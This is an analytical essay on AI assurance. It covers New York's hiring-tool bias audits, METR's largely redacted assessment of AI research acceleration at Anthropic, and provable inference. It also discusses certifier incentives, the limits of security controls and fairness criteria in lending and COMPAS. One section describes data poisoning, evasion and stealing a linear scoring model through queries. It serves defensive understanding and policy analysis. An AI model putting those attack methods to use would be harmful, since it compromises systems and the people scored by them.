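
### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The department's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told a city council committee that employers may not use such a tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit. They must also notify candidates, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains.

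An independent auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law sets no pass mark, not even the four-fifths ratio that US agencies use as a rule of thumb, and doesn't itself stop an employer from using a tool with a poor result. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

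Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this to mean that the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions that people reached from other evidence. An employer that weighs a score equally with several other factors can conclude that it needs no audit.

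*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover it. Employers with poor results have the most reason to read the law narrowly, so the 18 published audits are unlikely to be typical.

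The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT company, reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. If they were right, the city had missed nearly all of the problems, and its finding that a company was in order was very weak evidence that the company complied.

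The department had also relied on complaints, but it received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls, only three reached the right place. Better call handling would not have solved the problem. As DiNapoli pointed out in a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), candidates often don't know that AI is screening them, and people can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

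### What assessors may see and publish

The Comptroller's staff could check what employers had published, but assessors of a leading AI company need access that only the company can give. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

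METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Benchmark scores alone gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions, so METR's conclusion depended a good deal on other evidence.

Most of that evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and identify where they mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that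 readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Access did make a difference. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version had much less reason to suspect.

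Members of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give them the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

People who can't see the evidence have to judge the evaluator instead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for independence that include holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with close social ties to a client might have to turn down the audit.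 Losing access could also hurt an evaluator much as losing a fee would.

However, readers have more reason to believe METR when it accepts a company's argument because it has publicly rejected one before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report inferred too much from a staff survey.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. One reason is that outsiders can then judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. A credit-scoring vendor has a weaker case for secrecy than Anthropic does. It may want to hide its code, but publishing the error rates for groups A and B would reveal little that a competitor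 could copy.

### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography may let outsiders check some claims without seeing the secrets behind them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged developers to make claims that others can verify and surveyed ways to support this, including outside audits, rewards for finding bias, and secure hardware.

One such claim is that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. A provider might secretly use a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype for proving that neither happened. The provider first computes a commitment, a small file that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. For each reply, the provider then computes a proof that the reply came from the committed model. The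 user's software checks the proof against the commitment and should reject the proof if the provider used a different model.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment for a model with 400 billion parameters is made once and takes about 39 minutes. Checking a typical proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing the proofs takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. The developers don't promise that their paper, formal proofs and working code match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

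A similar method could help with the loan algorithm, which is tiny by comparison. The assessor could publish a commitment to version 3, and the lender could attach to each decision a proof that version 3 made it. The lender could then no longer show the auditors one algorithm and use another. The proof would not show that version 3 is accurate, or that a clerk entered the applicant's income correctly.

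Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that designers in this field have to make simplifying assumptions to turn a question of governance into a computation, and that these assumptions are often wrong in ways a dishonest company can exploit. A mathematically sound proof may then lead people to trust that company more. For example, a vendor could prove that version 3 makes the wrong decision in under 5% of a secret set of test cases. If the vendor picked easy cases, the proof would be correct, but the lender would learn almost nothing about how version 3 performs on its own applicants. An independent assessor could choose the cases instead, but then the lender would again have to trust the assessor.

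### Making false passes rarer

Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies for markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Edelman found little reason to think these remedies worked for privacy seals. TRUSTe offered no guarantee, and its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications. Its brand also kept attracting sites that damaged the brand's reputation.

Edelman therefore proposed making certifiers liable for negligence, which would give them a reason to fail bad products whether or not their clients liked it. But liability can take years to establish. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over PIP's implants in 2021, eleven years after inspectors exposed the fraud. Certifiers might also respond by further narrowing what their certificates cover. A borrower who was refused a loan would find it particularly hard to win a case, since she would have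 to prove that a better audit would have got her the loan. Edelman's more modest proposal, that regulators publish complaints about certified firms, would cost less and give readers some evidence about certificates that should not have been granted.

The best evidence for changing how certifiers are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the normal system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams repeat some of the measurements.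 They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment achieved by itself. Repeating the measurements may have mattered just as much. A financial regulator could copy both by randomly assigning auditors to lenders and having a second team retest a sample of algorithms. This would be harder in a voluntary scheme, because a lender that disliked its assigned auditor could leave.

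Accreditation is easier to introduce because the institutions already exist. An accreditation body can watch a certifier at work and withdraw its approval. But the certifiers it oversees pay its fees, and official approval of TÜV Rheinland didn't prevent the PIP scandal. Professional registers would set standards for individual assessors and could remove the worst. They would help with the shortage of skills, or at least reveal it, but a registered assessor would still have an incentive to please the client.

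The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, aimed to encourage a profession of independent AI assessors. It counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and forecast that the market would be worth more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent assessors were a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, work on what information assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund. These measures address skills and access to information more directly than the problem that clients choose and pay their assessors.

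The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The label neither withdraws the plan nor commits the present government to it.

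## What security controls establish and what they leave out

Even an honest and competent certifier examines only what its criteria cover, and many of the certificates and reports that software vendors show buyers cover security. Security controls protect three properties of a system and its data: confidentiality (only authorised people can read information), integrity (nobody can alter it without authorisation) and availability (authorised people can use it when they need it).

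### From three properties to controls

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, works much like ISO/IEC 42001, but the risks a company must manage are to confidentiality, integrity and availability, as the certifier DQS explains. The standard's current reference list has 93 controls, down from 114, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

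A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's report on a vendor's controls. *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets out the criteria for evaluating them. A type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period and describes the accountant's tests. The report may cover security alone, so a buyer has to check which of the five categories the vendor chose.

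SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, written mainly for US federal agencies. NIST (2025) issued the current release in August 2025, with changes that make software updates more secure.

| Property | In the loan example | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised staff can read applicants' payslips | Access restrictions | Protection of confidential data until disposal | Least privilege: each person gets only the access the job needs |
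| Integrity | Nobody can secretly change an income figure or the model | Change management | Prevention of unauthorised changes | Integrity checks on software and data |
| Availability | Staff can get a score when they need one | Backups | Controls that keep the system accessible | Protection against denial-of-service attacks |

### What AI adds

An attacker can corrupt an AI system without breaking into it in the usual sense. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false examples in the training data, such as invented repayment records that make one employer's staff look like perfect borrowers. In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the model misjudges.

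An attacker can also steal a model by querying it. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant. The formula contains 21 unknown numbers, so an outsider who sees the exact scores for 21 suitably varied applications can solve for all of them. More complex models take many more queries.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's newest draft classification of such attacks and is open for comment until 18 December. It focuses particularly on AI agents, according to NIST's bulletin.

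NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of AI system. It planned to publish the first volumes for comment by June 2026, but when it renamed the project on 20 October, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only a concept paper and a January outline. In the outline, NIST (2026) extends least privilege to training software and AI agents, and recommends monitoring for poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract the model.

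The companion Cyber AI Profile is at a similar stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its examples of systems to secure include those that insurers use to set premiums, but "considerations beyond cybersecurity are outside the scope". NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists working sessions in April and May 2026 but no later draft.

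*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished European standard from ETSI, a standards body best known for telecommunications. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Because it has no annex connecting its clauses to the EU AI Act, following it doesn't give a vendor a presumption of conformity with the Act.

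### Why trust depends on security

An assessor might find that version 3 of a lender's loan algorithm makes the wrong decision for 4% of applicants. That result is evidence about next month's decisions only if the lender is still using version 3 then. If someone can change the model unnoticed, the result may describe a version that is no longer in use.

A cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file, helps prevent this. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. The assessor can print the hash of version 3 in its report, and the lender can check that its installed copy has the same hash. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for model components they supply to others, and requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use.

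A hash of a model file covers only that file. If a lender stores its cut-off score elsewhere, a manager can raise it from 600 to 650 and change who gets a loan without changing the hash. ETSI recommends that developers log changes to a model's configuration, but doesn't require it.

The test record also needs protection, because a vendor that could edit it might change 60 errors to 48. A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. But a signed record can still be incomplete or false, as Li and Xia (2026) point out in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, a conceptual paper about AI agents that act across companies.

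Suppose the algorithm's real error rate is 5.5%, above the vendor's 5% limit. The vendor tests it on ten separate samples of 1,000 cases, signs all ten results and shows the lender only the best. Each sample has about an 18% chance of showing an error rate of 4.8% or less, so the chance that at least one does is about 87%. The lender could use the signature to check that the result was genuine and unaltered, but not to learn that the vendor had withheld the other nine.

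### A secure algorithm that fails applicants

Suppose the lender passes every security check, but version 3 makes the wrong decision for 1% of group A and 9% of group B.

| Security check | Result | What an applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff changed the model | Pass | Whether the authorised version predicts repayment well |
| The installed version matches the tested one | Pass | Whether it wrongly refuses more people in her group |
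| The lender encrypts applicants' data | Pass | Why it refused her |
| The system was available 99.9% of the time | Pass | Whether anyone can reverse the decision |

Good integrity controls could even preserve the fault, because they keep the lender's flawed model as it is until someone with authority changes it.

Security engineers try to ensure that a system does what its owner intends even when someone attacks it. The attacker might be a thief, a dishonest applicant or an angry employee, but is rarely the owner. Trust also depends on whether other people can accept what the owner intends and what the system does to them. If a lender deliberately sets its cut-off to exclude small borrowers, there is no attack for security controls to stop, but those borrowers may still have reason to distrust the system.

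One of the two uses in NIST's outline is an algorithm that screens job applicants' CVs and learns from later interviews and hires. The outline mentions bias once, as something a minor configuration change might introduce. An employer whose past hiring was biased could train a biased model without an attack or a configuration change. A security document doesn't have to address this, and the outline is incomplete, but conformity with it isn't a sign that job applicants are treated fairly.

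ETSI's standard mentions affected people, but it defines "affected entities" as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes the refused borrower. That may be a drafting error, but even a more sensible definition would help her little. The standard only recommends supporting affected entities during and after a cybersecurity incident, which a wrongful refusal is not.

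NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recognises the problem and lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among those it calls undesirable.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The usual security advice is to reveal less about a model. NIST's outline repeats a warning from an earlier taxonomy that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". ETSI recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let users reverse engineer its non-public parts, and suggests limiting how often outsiders can query it.

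An outside examiner needs much of the same access to a model as a thief trying to copy it. Supporting a claim that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the vendor allows 100 queries a day, those tests take 300 days, but a thief who needs 21 exact scores to copy the formula can finish on the first day. The examiner could copy the formula too, but the vendor's terms might forbid it. A query limit better protects a complex model, or one that reveals only whether it would approve the loan.

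Security engineers have long been wary of relying on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle doesn't fully apply to lending, because a scoring formula has no key, and an applicant who knows the formula may lie about whatever the lender doesn't verify. Lenders therefore have reason to verify incomes and perhaps to keep some fraud checks secret. But this risk is a poor reason to hide the error rates for groups A and B, since knowing them wouldn't help anyone falsify an application.

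Security practice also offers a model for outside scrutiny. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, so an outsider who finds a way to break into the loan system can learn whom to tell. The standard doesn't require a similar channel for reporting that the system wrongly refuses too many people in group B.

### Privacy and accuracy for small groups

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this risk by making the output almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Its basic form ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The usual method is to add random noise. NIST's outline lists differential privacy as a possible control.

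The noise does more damage to figures about small groups. Suppose the lender publishes the number of wrong decisions in each group and protects each number with Laplace noise, a standard choice. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 decisions when ε is 0.1, whatever the size of the group:

| Group | Applicants | Wrong decisions | True error rate | Standard deviation of the noise |
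|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of group B | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 1.4 percentage points |
| Self-employed people in group B | 50 | 15 | 30% | 28 percentage points |

An outsider could still see that group B has a high error rate, but would learn almost nothing about its self-employed members. Raising ε to 1 would reduce the noise for the smaller group to 2.8 points, but would weaken the privacy guarantee.

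Training with differential privacy can also make a model less accurate for small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained models to classify faces by gender, using roughly 30,000 images, of which about 500 showed darker-skinned people. Adding differential privacy reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. The model trained without it was already less accurate for darker-skinned faces, so differential privacy widened an existing gap.

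The training method limits how much any one example can change the model, and then adds noise. Examples from a small group would often change the model more without the limit, because it has seen few others like them, so the limit removes more of the information they contain. The experiment used faces, and the effect on loan decisions would depend on the data and the level of privacy.

A lender could collect more data about the small group, weaken the privacy guarantee or accept lower accuracy. Some members of the group might gladly give up some privacy for better decisions, while others might have good reason not to. A security team can implement whichever option is chosen, but its expertise doesn't give it the right to make that decision for them.

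### Would a broader idea of security be enough?

One reply is that these examples define security too narrowly. AICPA's processing integrity category covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and whether systems "achieve the aim or purpose for which they exist". If a vendor promised its customers that error rates would never differ between groups by more than two percentage points, an accountant could examine the controls behind that promise. Similarly, a broad definition of safety could count a wrongful refusal as a harm to prevent.

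This has practical advantages because lenders already have security budgets, incident procedures and staff who know how to investigate a failure. Building all of these again to handle unfair decisions would be wasteful.

However, AICPA's criteria mostly concern whether controls meet "the entity's objectives", which in a SOC 2 examination include the company's commitments to its customers. The vendor's customer is the lender, so a refused applicant benefits only if the lender demanded a commitment on her behalf. Judging a system by its purpose has the same weakness as Simion and Kelp's account of trustworthiness, since a lender and an applicant may disagree about what the algorithm is for.

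Widening the definition of security would also make certificates harder to interpret. A buyer who sees "secure" might assume that the assessor had checked for unfair treatment, when the assessor had checked only passwords and backups. And if privacy and accuracy for small groups both count as security, a choice between them can look like a technical detail, and the people it harms may never learn that anyone made it. It seems better to use security teams and procedures for these problems but keep claims about them separate from claims about security.

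### Why assurance drifts towards security

Security controls are comparatively easy to specify and check. An auditor can test whether a lender closes former employees' accounts within 24 hours by taking 30 people who left and comparing when each one left with when their account was closed. Another auditor would almost certainly get the same answer. To find out whether the lender's algorithm wrongly refuses too many people in a particular group, the auditor needs to know who belongs to the group, estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, and have someone decide how many wrongful refusals are too many.

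NIST is developing its overlays by matching known attacks to controls, and the outline lists each control with the codes of the attacks it addresses. Faults that can occur without an attacker have no code, so this method is unlikely to produce controls for them. Similarly, ETSI's standard requires version control and security testing but only recommends explainable outputs.

Lenders probably also have more financial reason to audit their passwords than their loan refusals. A data breach can lead to fines and lost customers, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant.

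Even for security, it is much easier for auditors to check that controls exist and that staff follow them than to establish whether those controls would stop a capable attacker. A lender that wants evidence about how it treats applicants has to include that question in the audit's scope from the start, for example by setting a maximum gap in error rates and a deadline for reviewing complaints. It should expect this evidence to cost more and be less certain.

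## Fairness as a choice that measurement cannot settle

A lender that sets a maximum gap in error rates between two groups still has to decide whether to count wrongful approvals, wrongful refusals or both. Closing the gap in one can widen the gap in the other. Researchers have proposed many statistical criteria of fairness for such decisions and proved that several of the most attractive ones usually can't all be met at once.

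### Five criteria applied to one lender

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of groups A and B. This time 800 people in group A and 500 in group B would repay a loan, and the algorithm makes more mistakes than in the earlier examples:

| Decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 720 | 80 |
| Group A, refused | 80 | 120 |
| Group B, approved | 450 | 50 |
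| Group B, refused | 50 | 450 |

A real lender would have to estimate the figures for refused applicants, but the example treats them as known. Approved applicants who repay are true positives (TP), and approved applicants who default are false positives (FP). Refused applicants who would have repaid are false negatives (FN), and refused applicants who would have defaulted are true negatives (TN). Each criterion requires a particular rate to be equal in both groups:

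| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate: (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants | 80% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | True-positive rate: TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| Equal false-positive rates | False-positive rate: FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 40% | 10% |
| Predictive parity | Precision: TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration | Share who repay among people with score *s*, for every *s* | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |

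The algorithm satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails demographic parity, and it approves 40% of would-be defaulters in group A but 10% of those in group B.

Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. If the lender scores some applicants at 70%, the same share of them should repay in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the groups' scores may be spread differently above the cut-off. Suppose every approved applicant scores either 95% or 60%, and the scores are accurate. If 90% of one group's borrowers have the higher score but only half of the other's do, 91.5% of the first group's borrowers repay, compared with 77.5% of the second's.

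Different people have reason to care about different rates. The lender wants to know what share of its borrowers will repay, which is precision. An applicant who would repay wants to know her chance of getting the loan, which is the true-positive rate. Some measures even make group A seem to be the group treated unfairly. The algorithm misjudges 16% of group A and 10% of group B, and 40% of the people it refuses in group A would have repaid, compared with 10% in group B.

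### The four-fifths rule

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) contains a rule of thumb for hiring. If an employer selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, US agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule doesn't apply to lending, but analysts often use it there. Here the ratio of approval rates is 50% ÷ 80%, or 0.625, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

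The lender could reach 0.8 by approving 640 people in group B. Only 500 people in that group would repay, so precision would fall to 78% even if the lender approved all of them. If the lender chose the extra 140 borrowers at random from those it had refused, precision would be about 73%. Alternatively, the lender could approve only 625 people in group A. Even if it first dropped all 80 defaulters, it would have to refuse 95 people who would have repaid.

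| Policy | Approval ratio | True-positive rate (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present algorithm | 0.625 | 90%, 90% | 40%, 10% | 90%, 90% |
| Approve 640 in group B, at best | 0.8 | 90%, 100% | 40%, 28% | 90%, 78% |
| Approve 625 in group A, at best | 0.8 | 78%, 90% | 0%, 10% | 100%, 90% |

More approvals might not help group B, because at least 90 of the 140 extra borrowers would default, and a default damages a person's credit record. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu and colleagues, showed mathematically that equalising approval rates can lower a disadvantaged group's average credit score over time.

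The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which is close to parity, but the lender refuses the second group five times as often as the first.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these criteria became widely known through an argument about criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by a company then called Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants had been arrested again within two years. It counted every score above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these rates:

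| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, since black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at similar rates. Anthony Flores and colleagues also found that the scores were calibrated.

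ProPublica answered that the tool might serve judges well but looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classed as future criminals. Both sides had calculated their rates correctly from the same data. A judge who sees a high score needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the risk of getting a high score.

Chouldechova shows how the unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a higher-risk score adds a fixed penalty, black defendants who don't reoffend would serve longer on average than white defendants who don't, by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. With a ten-month penalty and ProPublica's rates, the difference would be about two months.

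According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the precision figures but hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still stands.

A more difficult problem is that the data count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the record exaggerates how much black people reoffend, and no one can detect this from the rates in the table. Lending data can be skewed in a similar way. If a lender charges group B higher interest, some borrowers in that group may default because of the higher interest, and the next algorithm trained on the data will rate group B as risky.

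### Why the criteria conflict

Northpointe could not have equalised both kinds of error while keeping precision equal. Chouldechova proved this with a simple identity, in which *p* is the base rate (here, the share of a group that would repay), PPV is precision, and FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is the ratio of people who would repay to people who would default. The second is the ratio of false positives to true positives, and TPR is the ratio of true positives to people who would repay. Multiplying all three gives the ratio of false positives to people who would default, which is the false-positive rate.

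In group A, the base rate is 80%, so FPR = 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4. In group B, it is 50%, so FPR = 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1. If precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups, group A's false-positive rate must be four times group B's. A more accurate algorithm might achieve a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, but its precision would then be 97% in group A and 90% in group B.

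For COMPAS, the first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio of false-positive rates is larger, about 1.9, because COMPAS also caught 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white reoffenders. Its slightly higher precision for black defendants partly offset this effect. Some imbalance was inevitable given the different base rates, but not necessarily one of this size.

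Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their version of calibration is stricter than Chouldechova's because the score must match the repayment rate in each group, so 70% of the people with a score of 70% must repay. They also require balance: people who would repay must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who would default. They showed that a score can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

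If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Call the average score *x* for people who would repay and *y* for people who would default. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* is 0.9 in both groups, *y* must be 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B. When base rates differ, *x* and *y* can both match across the groups only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the scores predict perfectly who will repay.

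The theorem applies no matter how the lender produces its scores. Replacing the algorithm with experienced loan officers wouldn't avoid the conflict, although it might make it harder to see.

### Whether unequal rates are unfair

Some philosophers reply that these results show a conflict between statistics, not within fairness. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm that predicts the tosses from those biases alone. Suppose there are two rooms of 100 people. In the first, 80 people have coins that land heads 90% of the time, and in the second, 80 people have coins that land heads 60% of the time. The other 20 people in each room have coins that land heads 10% of the time. The algorithm predicts heads when a coin's chance of heads is above 50%. Among people whose coins land tails, it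 wrongly predicts heads for about 31% in the first room and 64% in the second.

The algorithm uses all the relevant information and applies the same rule to everyone, so it does not seem to treat anyone unfairly. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. If so, the impossibility results pose no dilemma, because a lender can calibrate its scores and need not meet the other criteria.

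The argument refutes the view that a gap in false-positive rates is unfair in itself. But a lender has to estimate applicants' chances of repaying from the information it chooses to collect, and it might record salaries but not years of punctual rent payments. If people in group B are less likely to have a regular salary, the algorithm will be worse at identifying the good borrowers among them. A low true-positive rate for group B would be a clue that this had happened.

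Checking calibration could miss the problem entirely. Suppose the lender gives everyone in group A a score of 80% and everyone in group B a score of 50%, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 60%, the lender approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, including the 500 people who would have repaid. It seems best to treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, though the investigation may find nothing unfair. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

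### How close a compromise can come

Practitioners rarely need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues argued that many models can satisfy several fairness criteria at once if small gaps are acceptable, and they found such models on five real datasets.

Suppose a regulator allows gaps between groups of up to five percentage points on each measure. If 80% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, an algorithm could stay within the limit with a true-positive rate of 90% in both groups, false-positive rates of 40% and 35%, and precision of 90% and 86%. If only 50% of group B would repay, the same error rates would give a precision of 72% for that group, which is outside the limit. To stay within it, the lender would need a much better algorithm, for example one with the same true-positive rate but false-positive rates of 12.5% and 7.5%, which would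 give precision of 97% and 92%.

This fits another theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. Better data can therefore ease the conflict, and a lender should look for such data before it sacrifices one group's interests to another's. But the theorem doesn't establish how close is close enough. Somebody still has to decide whether a five-point gap is acceptable, and which gap to tolerate if they can't all be that small.

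### What the bias standards leave open

ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), traces unwanted bias to human judgement, data and engineering decisions. It describes several fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equality of opportunity, and ways to treat bias during a system's life. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) gives more detail on treating unwanted bias in models that sort cases into classes or predict a number. A credit-scoring vendor could use it to choose techniques such as rebalancing the training data. But the difficult question is which bias counts as "unwanted". A lender that wants equal approval rates would treat the gap between 80% and 50% as unwanted, while one that wants equal precision might leave it alone.

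NIST's Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is the broadest of the three. It covers systemic bias, which comes from institutions and history, as well as statistical and human bias. It also warns against relying on technical fixes alone. A lender that followed it might ask whether past discrimination had reduced group B's savings, whether the training data included too few self-employed people, and whether loan officers overrode refusals more often for group A.

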